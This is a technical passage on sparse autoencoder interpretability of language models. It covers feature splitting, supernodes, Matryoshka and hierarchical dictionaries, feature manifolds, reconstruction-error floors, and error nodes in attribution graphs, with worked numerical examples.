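One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents for "the" in different contexts. Till would break each of these down into "the" and a subject. Bricken and colleagues thought the combinations were probably real to some extent. A model that only added a "the" direction to a "physics" direction could only sum two sets of predictions, one for words that follow "the" and one for words common in physics. A separate direction for "the" in physics allows sharper predictions. Bricken and colleagues suggested one could still describe all of these latents as a single family with two coordinates, the token and the context.

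To trace families across dictionaries, they measured how closely pairs of latents were related. They calculated the cosine similarity between the two latents' activations on the tokens where the first was active, did the same for the tokens where the second was active, and kept the higher value. They linked the two latents if this value was above about 0.4, a cut-off they chose to keep the diagram readable while still showing some of the splitting. A higher cut-off would break up some families and a lower one would merge others, so grouping latents into families replaces the choice of dictionary size with the choice of a cut-off.

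### Supernodes

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs also use groups of latents. An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model arrives at its next token on one prompt. Most of its nodes are active latents, and error nodes represent what the dictionary misses. Its lines show how strongly one node influences another. The latents come from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that learns to predict the outputs of some of the model's layers. Researchers then merge related latents by hand into "supernodes".

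In one prompt, the model had to complete the acronym for a phrase that included the word "Digital". Three latents responded to that word in different spellings and contexts. The researchers merged them because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym and all three promoted the same later latents. Keeping them separate might make sense on a prompt about digital cameras.

Grouping latents into supernodes partly makes up for splitting. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent active on all twelve. Latents of this kind became less general as the dictionary grew. A "say 'during'" supernode restores the general description, but the latents in it change from prompt to prompt.

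The researchers grouped latents by the contexts in which they were active, by their effects or by their connections, depending on the claim they wanted to make. They also tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to form the groups. The model reads descriptions of the 50 most influential latents, proposes named groups, sorts the other latents into them in batches, then merges or drops some groups. On 15 graphs that people had already annotated, the model's groups scored at least as well as the human ones on automated measures of interpretability.

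Another test used questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas before naming the state capital. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* reports that the pipeline found a group for the intermediate step on 97 of 100 prompts. The pipeline sets how fine the groups are based on the prompt. For the Dallas question, it might merge the surrounding Southern states but keep Texas separate.

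*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* replaces this judgement with fixed rules that group latents by how they respond to a few test prompts about chosen concepts. The rules make the grouping repeatable, but someone still has to choose the concepts.

An explanation that uses supernodes depends less on the dictionary and more on the question. This is reasonable for a single answer, because the explanation needs only the distinctions that affect that answer. But a group chosen for one prompt is weak evidence of a unit that the model uses elsewhere.

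### Nested dictionaries

As Dorrell argues, plain SAEs break up hierarchies whether or not the model has them, so splitting is not evidence that the model lacks general features. Several newer types of SAE are designed to keep general and specific latents side by side.

The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, developed. The researcher chooses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$, the last of which is the full dictionary. Leaving out a term that keeps latents from dying, the loss is

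$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \Big\| x - b_d - \sum_{i=1}^{m_j} f_i(x)\, d_i \Big\|_2^2 .$$

The first $m_1$ latents have to reconstruct the activation vector as well as they can by themselves, then the first $m_2$, and so on. Each of these nested sets is called a prefix.

The labrador example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the shortest prefix includes the "dog" latent but not the "labrador" latent, and a text contains both properties at strength 1. If the "dog" latent is inactive on this text, the shortest prefix reconstructs neither property and has a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to that term of the loss, whereas it would lower the loss of an ordinary SAE with $\lambda = 0.1$ by only about 0.06. But this works only if a prefix ends between the two latents. If both are in the shortest prefix, or both enter at the same later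 size, every prefix contains both or neither, and absorption does not increase the error.

Bussmann and colleagues trained Matryoshka SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents. At an L0 of 40, they compared with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs as follows:

| | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 1 | 3 |
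| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Absorption fell by about 90%, but the reconstructions explained two percentage points less variance and training took about 50% longer. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the reconstructions back into the model, it predicted text about equally well with either type of SAE, at least at higher L0.

Another experiment used a small model trained on children's stories. An ordinary SAE with 300 latents had one for female words such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". With 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent and the general one was inactive on it. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had both a "Lily" latent and a general female-word latent that was active on "Lily". An explanation based on the general latent would therefore hold at 300 latents, fail for "Lily" at 1,000, and hold again in the Matryoshka SAE.

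Nested training can recover a hierarchy that is present in the data. On artificial data with a known tree of 20 features, the Matryoshka SAE found nearly the right directions and kept parent features active when their children were, while the ordinary SAE did not.

Matryoshka training might also impose a hierarchy. Suppose two features are equally common, never occur together and have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.1. If a prefix has room for only one latent, the average squared error is 0.495 when that latent matches one of the features and 0.45 when it points halfway between them. Training therefore favours a shared "parent" latent, even if the model has no general property that covers both features.

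A latent for a real parent feature can also have the wrong direction. If every dog in the data belongs to one of three equally common breeds, the best single latent for a short prefix combines "dog" with a third of each breed. This latent has a cosine similarity of 0.87 with "dog", so subtracting its contribution also removes some information about breeds. Nesting can therefore correct an explanation of when a latent is active but leave the explanation imprecise about the output.

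If the hierarchy is a property of the model, the same general latents should reappear when researchers retrain the SAE. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* notes that nesting does not guarantee this across training runs or sparsity levels.

### Other hierarchical SAEs

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an SAE whose encoder is based on an older algorithm called matching pursuit. The encoder picks the latent that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats this on what remains for a fixed number of steps. If "pet" has strength 1, "cat" has strength 0.5 and their directions are perpendicular, it picks "pet" first and then "cat". But if the dictionary also contains a "pet and cat" latent halfway between them, the encoder picks that one first because it matches the vector better (1.06 against 1). Matching pursuit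 therefore does not by itself rule out composed latents.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the hierarchy into the SAE. A small top-level SAE represents general concepts, and other small SAEs, each working in a few dimensions, represent their special cases. The design follows earlier evidence that a language model represents a category such as "dog" with one direction for whether the category applies and a small subspace in which each breed is a different point.

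Researchers who want to discover hierarchies rather than build them in need a test for which latents are parents and children. A common one is whether the parent is active on nearly all the inputs where the child is. *Tree SAE* shows that this test can pair latents with unrelated meanings. One latent was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but it was also weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so a latent for those two words counted as one of its children. Another latent had no clear meaning but was active on 20% of all tokens, so it counted as the parent of many others. *Tree SAE* reports similar false pairs in Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. Peng and colleagues used a test of this kind, so some of their parent-child pairs may also be unrelated in meaning.

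The proposed remedy adds a condition on directions. Let $d_c^*$ be the direction of a linear probe trained to detect when the child is active. The score of a pair is

$$S = \min\big(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\big),$$

which is high only if both the child's direction $d_c$ and the parent's direction $d_p$ point partly along the probe's. The political latent scored much lower than the real children of the time latent. But the probe learns from the SAE's own activations, so a high score shows that two latents belong together in the dictionary, not that the model uses the pair. The Tree SAE also switches off any child whose assigned parent is inactive, so its parents are active with their children by design.

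### Latents around a circle

Some properties vary continuously or in a cycle. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) also found curved arrangements for colours, ages and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. Researchers call such a curve or surface a feature manifold. Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that manifolds might explain why latents kept splitting, since some manifolds can't be described by a unique finite list of directions.

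The simplest example is a circle of radius 1, on which all points are equally common. Suppose a dictionary has $n$ latents evenly spaced around it and uses only the nearest one for each point. A point at an angle $\theta$ from its nearest latent then has a squared error of $\sin^2\theta$, and the average over the circle is

$$E(n) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{2\pi/n}\right) \approx \frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}.$$

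If only one latent can be active at a time, 8 latents spaced evenly around a circle reconstruct the points on it with an error of about 5% of the vectors' squared length. With 80 latents, the error is about 0.05%. If two latents can be active at once, four that point right, left, up and down describe every point exactly. For example, the point (0.6, −0.8) is 0.6 of "right" plus 0.8 of "down". The circle is the same in all three cases, so the number of latents shows how finely the dictionary divides it, not how many things the model represents.

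Tiling can make a sound explanation appear to fail. Each latent covers an arc of 45 degrees in the dictionary of 8, and 30 degrees in one of 12. Suppose both dictionaries have a latent that points straight up. The new latent covers only two thirds of the old one's arc, but together with its two neighbours it covers twice that arc. No group of new latents matches the old latent, so an explanation that relies on the old latent fails the usual test. An explanation in terms of the plane, such as "the output becomes more likely the closer the point is to the top", holds in all these dictionaries.

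Real weekday latents seem to combine a circle with a hierarchy. Bussmann and Leask found that the single weekday latent in a small dictionary was close to the mean of the individual days' directions in a larger one. Seven directions evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero would have a mean of zero. The days must therefore share a component, and the circle can describe only how they differ.

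### Surfaces that use up latents

If four latents describe a circle exactly, it may seem odd that an SAE would use more. The reason is again the L1 penalty. Two neighbouring latents can reconstruct any point between them exactly, and their total activation is on average

$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

which is 1.27 for 4 latents, 1.05 for 8 and 1.0005 for 80. Each extra latent lowers the penalty slightly. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on a circle, the loss kept falling until there were dozens of latents. On spheres with more dimensions, it was still falling at 10,000.

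These latents could otherwise represent rarer features. To study this competition, Michaud and colleagues assumed that the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that giving it $n_i$ latents reduces its loss to $n_i^{-\beta}$. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features found grows in proportion to the dictionary size $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

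$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary 100 times larger would find only about 25 times as many features. In one simulation, a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features because a single common manifold took up so many latents. Under these conditions, a larger dictionary would mostly describe common surfaces in finer detail, whereas Peng and colleagues expect it to add rarer atoms.

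Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs behave this way. Their main evidence against it comes from artificial surfaces where the vectors also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2, as Engels and colleagues had observed in real models. On these surfaces, SAEs stopped at about two latents per dimension, which gives the four described above for a circle.

The encoder is probably the cause, because it compares a weighted sum with a fixed threshold. A latent that is active within 45 degrees of its direction for vectors of length 1 is active within 69 degrees for length 2 and never active for length 0.5. Narrow tiles therefore do not work for all lengths at once. The experiments used ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, which both have this limit. A TopK SAE compares latents with each other, so it might still tile such surfaces.

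Estimates of $\alpha$ do not help much. In two SAEs from Gemma Scope, latent frequency fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which Michaud and colleagues took to imply an $\alpha$ of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But the slope in their formula is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, which the model does not allow.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for latents with nearly identical directions, which fine tiling should produce. On a circle, neighbours have a cosine similarity above 0.97 only if there are at least 26 latents. In some of the Gemma Scope SAEs, between 10 and 100 latents were this close to another. They examined one such SAE and found that the nearest neighbour of each of these latents was dead. This is evidence against very fine tiling of simple surfaces in these SAEs, but a dictionary could still tile a surface coarsely, or tile one with more dimensions.

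### Finding a surface from its latents

Bhalla and colleagues say that an SAE captures a manifold if a small, fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on it to within a chosen error. They tested this on artificial data in 128 dimensions, using SAEs with 512 latents. The SAEs captured manifolds best with about four active latents per input. With fewer active latents, unrelated manifolds shared latents. With many more, redundant latents were active at each point and became less specific. Sparsity settings can determine whether a manifold appears as a compact group, as well as whether a parent latent survives.

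Grouping latents by similar direction can miss members of a group, since "right" and "up" are perpendicular although both belong to the circle. Bhalla and colleagues therefore looked at which latents tend to be active together and which tend to exclude each other, as latents covering narrow arcs on opposite sides of a circle do. On the artificial data, this method sorted the latents into the correct surfaces. They caution that it is less reliable in real SAEs, where some latents respond to more than one thing.

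Any method that groups latents needs a cut-off for how strongly two latents must be related, so researchers still have to choose a scale. But they can test the result by changing the dictionary size. Whether a dictionary puts 8, 12 or 80 latents on a circle, their directions lie in the same plane. If a group gains latents as the dictionary grows but still spans the same few dimensions, the model probably has a surface there. If the group spans more dimensions at each larger size, it may only reflect the cut-off.

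### Whether the model uses the larger unit

Researchers usually test supernodes by suppressing all of a group's latents at once. On the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", suppressing either the "Michael Jordan" group or the "sport" group made "basketball" much less likely. This shows that something in each group matters, but the test could give the same result if only one latent in the group mattered.

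A stricter test would move activation from one member to another while keeping the group's total constant. If the output stayed the same, the members would be interchangeable for that output. The base64 family would probably pass when the test measures whether the model predicts more base64, but fail when it measures whether the model predicts a digit, because the digit latent promotes digits much less than the other members do. A group can therefore be the right unit for one behaviour and too coarse for another.

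Bussmann and colleagues report that removing latents in Matryoshka SAEs affected the intended concept more cleanly than removing latents in other SAEs. But they measured this on classifiers that read the activations, not on the text the model writes, and Chanin rejected at least one of the tests in an audit.

The most direct evidence for surfaces comes from Bhalla and colleagues, who gradually moved activations from the average for one value to the average for another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly, so changes in this part of the activation do affect the output. However, small steps between any two activation vectors would usually produce smooth changes, so the smoothness is weak evidence for a circle.

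Moving from Wednesday to Friday would be more informative. If the days lie evenly on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line between these two is in the direction of Thursday, at about 62% of the circle's radius. If each day has its own perpendicular direction, the midpoint contains equal amounts of Wednesday and Friday and no Thursday. An increase in the probability of "Thursday" at the midpoint would therefore favour the circle, and the explanation should then refer to a position in the plane rather than to separate latents for each day.

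## What the reconstruction error leaves out of an explanation

Latents, groups of latents and curved surfaces all describe the part of an activation vector that an SAE reconstructs. The rest is the reconstruction error, which researchers also call dark matter. The model's later layers use the whole vector, so an explanation built only from latents leaves out part of their input.

In the invented "Celsius" example, the model's answer depended on a number between 100 and 250. Suppose a dictionary has no latent for such numbers, so their direction stays in the reconstruction error. Subtracting a latent's contribution leaves that error in place, and the model would still predict "Celsius" from it, so a researcher could test every latent without finding the cause.

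The usual scores understate how much the reconstruction leaves out. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on OpenAI's GPT-4 and ran the model on its reconstructions. The SAE scored 98.2% on "loss recovered", but with these reconstructions GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of its computing power. Loss recovered was still high because its baseline is setting the activations to zero, which damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well.

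### A floor under the error

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the model. They found that the error falls as a power of the dictionary size $m$, but towards a floor above zero. With their fitted values, the fraction of variance unexplained is

$$L(m,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,m^{-(0.017 + 0.042 \ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085} ,$$

where $k$ is the number of active latents. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and it shrinks faster when more latents are active. The second term is the floor, which depends only on $k$. The formula gives these values:

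| Latents | $k$ | Error that shrinks with size | Floor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 32 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 16.8 million | 32 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 131,072 | 128 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 128 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

With 128 active latents, a dictionary must be about 23 times larger to halve the part of the reconstruction error that shrinks with dictionary size. At 16.8 million latents, three quarters of the remaining error is a floor that a larger dictionary would not remove. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

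Gao and colleagues had not expected a floor on reconstruction error, but including one improved their fits substantially. They suggested that unstructured noise in the activations might explain it. They also noted that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything with only one active at a time, by having a latent for every direction. The floor therefore describes dictionaries of the sizes researchers can reach, and extending it to unlimited dictionaries is a guess.

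Later estimates of the floor vary. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) extended the formula and refitted it to TopK SAEs with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents. With 32 active latents, it estimated a floor of about 8% rather than 20%. The floor may well differ between models, but it is also hard to estimate a limit from three sizes within a factor of four.

*The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of fits, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate a floor. At the six layers with more sizes, a curve with a floor fitted well, and at five of them it fitted better than three alternatives. Within each model, the floor was higher at layers where the activations had more curvature and a higher intrinsic dimension (the number of independent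 ways an activation can vary locally).

Undertraining may explain part of this result, because the largest Gemma Scope dictionaries were the furthest from fully trained. Before fitting, Zaher and colleagues dropped 19 of the 212 points because they did not follow the expected shape, for example where a larger dictionary had a higher error. Most of the dropped points came from the two largest sizes. Points affected by milder undertraining could pass this filter and flatten the curve, which would look like a floor. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) separates two training factors that could matter here, the number of distinct activations and the number of times the SAE is trained on them.

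Zaher and colleagues also trained SAEs on 150 artificial surfaces whose dimension and curvature varied independently. For surfaces with at least seven dimensions, dimension alone accounted for 82% of the variation in how quickly the reconstruction error fell as the dictionary grew. Curvature alone accounted for 51% of the variation in the error at the largest dictionary size, 4,096 latents. The SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly.

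From this they argue that when few latents are active, a surface's curvature leaves an error that even infinitely many latents cannot remove. This is too strong as a general claim. On the circle described earlier, with $n$ latents and one active at a time, the error falls as $1/n^2$, so it approaches zero as $n$ grows. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* likewise notes that curvature alone does not imply an error that cannot be removed.

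Curvature can still produce something close to an error floor. If single latents tile a surface of $d$ dimensions, halving the squared error takes $2^{d/2}$ times as many latents, which is 1.4 times as many for a circle but 1,024 times as many for a surface of 20 dimensions. A researcher who can train only ten times as many latents would find the 20-dimensional surface as hard to reconstruct fully as one with a real floor. Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error in real models would persist as the number of latents grows without limit.

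### Error hidden by one large direction

The fraction of variance explained can be close to 100% even if the SAE misses much of what distinguishes one text from another. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trace this to massive activations, which are unusually large values in a few dimensions of the activation vector at a few tokens. These values can make a single direction, the first principal component, account for nearly all of the variance.

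Suppose this direction holds 99% of the variance and an SAE reconstructs it perfectly, but explains only half of everything else. The SAE then explains 99.5% of the variance in total. If $w$ is the dominant direction's share and the SAE reconstructs it almost exactly, the relationship is

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w} ,$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{outside}}$ is the fraction of variance unexplained outside the dominant direction.

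Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models they tested, this unexplained share ranged from 12% to 33%. The SAEs were small, with four latents per dimension, and trained on only 5 million tokens, so larger ones might do better. But the total figure also understates the unexplained share in public dictionaries. In Gemma Scope 2, the unexplained fraction outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the overall fraction.

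The GPT-4 scaling law should be less affected, because Gao and colleagues scaled every activation vector to the same length before training. Delisle and Tan found that such normalisation greatly reduces the problem in other dictionaries. Zaher and colleagues limited the problem by excluding the tokens with the most extreme errors from their averages.

### Linear and nonlinear error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what the error contains. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and about 247,000 activation vectors. They fitted linear models on 150,000 of these vectors to predict the error from the activation vector, and tested them on the rest.

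A small example shows why a linear prediction might work. Suppose a model has three features with perpendicular directions, and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. The error is then

$$e = (a_3 \cdot x)\,a_3 ,$$

which is a linear function of the activation vector $x$. If the third feature is always either absent or at strength 2, the squared length of the error is 0 or 4, and $2\,(a_3 \cdot x)$ predicts it exactly.

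Other errors are not linear. Suppose the third feature has a latent, but the latent is active only when the feature's strength is above 0.5. At strength 0.3 the error has length 0.3, and at strengths 0 and 1 there is no error. No straight line passes through these three points.

Engels and colleagues could predict between 70% and 95% of the variation in the reconstruction error's squared length, although the predictions were worse in the first and last few layers. The error vector itself was harder to predict: a linear map explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, and less for SAEs with more latents or with more latents active at once.

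Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the original vectors. If the map were correcting only for this, the error it predicts would point in nearly the same direction as the activation. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5, so the map was correcting for more than length.

The map splits the error into two parts:

$$e = \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(e - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}} ,$$

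where $B$ is the fitted map. In a middle layer of each Gemma model, at a fixed L0, the linear error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. The same was true on individual tokens. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error also fell somewhat, though there were too few SAEs to be sure of the trend.

Different SAEs also had errors of similar size on the same tokens. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted much of the variation in a larger SAE's error. A behaviour that depends on badly reconstructed tokens is therefore likely to be hard to explain at both sizes, and explanations from the two dictionaries can agree because both reconstruct the same tokens badly.

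### Tests of the difference

A linear map can split any error into a linear and a nonlinear part, so Engels and colleagues tested whether the two parts differ in kind. They chose an SAE with about 16,000 latents, in which the two parts were about equally large, and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error. Its latents also scored about five percentage points lower on an automated interpretability test.

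These differences are consistent with the linear error containing more unlearned features, but they are small and come from one original SAE. If the linear error consisted mainly of features an SAE could easily learn, the new SAE should also have left much less than 54% unexplained.

When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's prediction loss fell roughly in proportion to the size of that part. The nonlinear error therefore can't be ignored as harmless noise. But the test doesn't show that the nonlinear error contains features the model represents, because correcting a reconstruction should lower the loss whatever caused the error.

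Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Gurnee that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised a model's loss more than random changes of the same size did. Later studies found no such gap when the random changes pointed along the difference between two real activations. This comparison is fairer because real activations vary mostly in directions that matter to the model.

### Features the dictionary has not learned

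Engels and colleagues propose that the error has three sources. Leaving out the constant $b_d$, one can write it as

$$e = \underbrace{\sum_{i > m} z_i a_i}_{\text{unlearned features}} + \underbrace{D(x)}_{\text{dense structure}} + \underbrace{\Big(\sum_{i \le m} z_i a_i - \hat{x}\Big)}_{\text{error the SAE introduces}} .$$

Here the SAE has tried to learn the $m$ most common features. The sources matter because each would affect an existing explanation differently.

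Unlearned features are the most hopeful case, since a larger dictionary can add them. Leask and colleagues found novel latents by stitching, and most of these lowered the smaller dictionary's error, which shows that larger dictionaries do add missing features. Frequency largely determines which features are learned first. Engels and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet by Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic, in which the frequency of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods predicted whether SAEs had learned them.

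Rare concepts need larger dictionaries because common concepts contribute more to the training loss. In Till's example, a composed latent displaced a rare feature for this reason. If one concept is a thousand times as common as another and equally strong, an extra latent that improves the description of the common concept by only 1% lowers the average error ten times as much as the first latent for the rare one. A dictionary can therefore have several latents for "the" in mathematical text and none for a rare chemical.

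Researchers can reduce reconstruction error by changing the training text instead of the dictionary size. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on a single domain explained about 15% to 20% more variance than the corresponding Gemma Scope SAEs, at every L0. A concept that is rare in general text can be common in a specialised collection. A specialised SAE can therefore learn some of what general SAEs leave out, although it may miss concepts from other domains.

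If the error contains only features that the small dictionary hasn't learned, an explanation written with that dictionary is incomplete, and a larger dictionary can extend it. The explanation's existing claims can stand, except those about a latent whose direction overlaps with that of a missing feature, as the "suggest, note, report" latent did with "make sure".

Dead latents reduce the number of rare concepts a dictionary can cover. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were active in a sample of 10 million tokens. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their own largest SAE by changing how they initialised and trained it.

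### Structure that sparse sums describe badly

Some information may be spread over too many directions for a few latents to capture. Suppose an activation has components of equal size that vary independently in 100 perpendicular directions. Ten active latents along those directions can reconstruct at most about a tenth of it. Adding latents to the dictionary does not help much, because the reconstruction is limited by how many are active at once. Random noise has this dense structure, but the model could also use many directions to represent something systematic.

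Dense structure is the greatest threat to an explanation because it can stay in the reconstruction error at every dictionary size. If the "Celsius" answer depended on dense structure, researchers could train ten dictionaries, find the same latents in each, and still leave the cause out of their explanation. Agreement between dictionaries is evidence that the shared latents are stable, but only weak evidence that they are all the model uses.

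The scaling curves are indirect evidence of dense structure. For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues extended the fitted curves to larger dictionaries, and the total error levelled off above the constant nonlinear error. If both extrapolations hold, some linear error would remain even after the SAE had learned every sparse feature. Dorrell shows that the training objective restricts what an optimal dictionary can leave out, so the error is not a representative sample of what the model represents.

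Engels and colleagues checked their method on data where they controlled both sources of error. They treated an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passed them through the SAE again, adding noise to the inputs to imitate dense structure and to the outputs to imitate errors that the SAE introduces. Their estimates of the two sources had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the amounts of added noise.

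The method worked less well on sums of random directions. Even without added noise, removing features changed the supposedly constant part of the error. How the method splits the error therefore depends on the geometry of the features, and the successful test used directions that an SAE had already found. If the missing features are arranged differently from those, the estimates could be wrong.

Engels and colleagues suggested adding a separate channel that passes a few directions through without sparsity, so that latents would not have to describe dense structure. An explanation that referred to those directions as well as to latents might be harder to read, but it would account for the directions' effects.

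### Errors the SAE introduces

An SAE can have a latent for the right feature and still give it the wrong activity or direction. Suppose an activation contains a feature at strength 4 and the SAE gives the matching latent an activity of 5. The error then contains the same direction at strength −1. Ablating the latent by subtracting its contribution leaves the activation with −1 of the feature instead of none, so the ablation exaggerates the feature's effect.

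Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear error consists mostly of such mistakes. To test whether the encoder caused them, they kept the decoder directions but replaced the encoder with a search for a good combination of latents on each input, using the same number of latents. The total unexplained variance fell by only 3% to 5%, and the nonlinear error hardly changed.

Either the nonlinear error does not come mainly from the encoder, or this search was not good enough to remove it. The decoder directions could be wrong, so that no choice of activities would reconstruct the vector well, or the error could be dense structure that a linear map cannot predict. A roughly constant nonlinear error therefore does not prove that the SAE created it.

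Delisle and Tan found a clearer case of an introduced error. Their TopK SAEs often reconstructed the dominant direction with several latents that pointed only partly along it and whose other components were supposed to cancel out. They reduced the error by removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This acts as a one-dimensional dense channel.

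In Qwen-2.5-7B, this lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 33.9% without increasing the number of active latents. In the other models tested, the reduction was only 0.8% to 4.9%. Where the dominant direction was strongest, replacing activations with reconstructions also did up to 44% less damage to the model's predictions. A better SAE can therefore remove some of what looks like an error floor.

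The cancelling latents can also mislead researchers looking for important features. In GPT-2, removing one latent raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 17%. Delisle and Tan repeated such removals in four models, taking out only the component outside the dominant direction. This still caused 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing the whole latent.

The other latents had cancelled this component, so it was largely absent from the model's original activation. Subtracting the latent therefore mostly adds something the activation didn't contain, instead of removing something the model uses. An explanation that lists the latent as a cause would be wrong, even though its measured effect is large.

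### Error nodes

An explanation of a whole computation has to deal with errors at many layers. The feature circuits that Marks and colleagues introduced in 2024 and Anthropic's attribution graphs both include errors as separate nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes building such a graph by replacing the model's MLP layers with transcoders, then adding back each transcoder's error on the prompt. The resulting model behaves exactly like the original on that prompt.

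The replacement model with added error terms matches the original model only on the prompt used to compute those errors, because they are fixed vectors. If a researcher changes "Dallas" in the prompt to another city, the stored errors no longer apply. The exact match is therefore not evidence that the latents explain the behaviour, since it would hold even if the transcoders were useless and the error nodes had to make up the whole difference.

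Researchers use two scores, defined in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), to measure how much the latents carry. The completeness score is the share of influence on each node's inputs that comes from nodes other than error nodes, averaged over nodes and weighted by their importance to the answer. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the answer that travels along paths with no error nodes.

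If 80% of the influence on each node comes from latents or input tokens and 20% comes from errors, the completeness score is 0.8. But if every path has three steps, only $0.8^3$, or about half, of the influence traces back to the prompt without passing through an error node, so the graph leaves about half of the computation unexplained.

Higher replacement and completeness scores do not always mean better latents. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares a method that shares a budget of active latents across layers with one that gives each layer a fixed number. With 360 active latents per token, sharing the budget raised the replacement score by 0.04 and the completeness score by 0.008, averaged over 100 prompts. A JumpReLU transcoder had the second-highest replacement score of the four types tested, despite the worst reconstructions. It used 452 active latents per token, which gave influence more paths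 around error nodes.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) gives the example of a graph built from all of a model's original neurons. It has a replacement score of 1.0 because neurons leave no error, yet many of those neurons are polysemantic. The score measures how much of the computation passes through named units, but not whether their names are correct.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) measured both scores on 300 conversations with two, four or six turns and found that the scores rose with conversation length. This may be because longer conversations spread the computation over more latents, or because the input tokens account for less of it. A high score on long conversations is therefore weak evidence that short ones are equally well explained.

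Researchers also cannot convert these scores into a fraction of variance. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that researchers use "dark matter" for several different quantities, including unexplained variance and the share of paths through error nodes. The size of an error does not determine its influence on a particular answer, which can be large for a small error or absent for a large one.

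Suppose error nodes carry half of the influence in a graph for the Dallas question. A researcher can still suppress the "Texas" latents in the real model and, if the correct capital becomes less likely, conclude that they contribute. But the researcher cannot conclude from the graph that the model reaches the answer only through "Texas", because another route might pass through the error nodes. A step that seems to be missing from the graph might also be in the error nodes.

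Error nodes also have no inputs in these graphs, so researchers cannot trace what produced them. Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the preceding parts of the model predicted 6% to 10% of the error in one SAE. Researchers could use this to trace some of an error to earlier latents, but not most of it.

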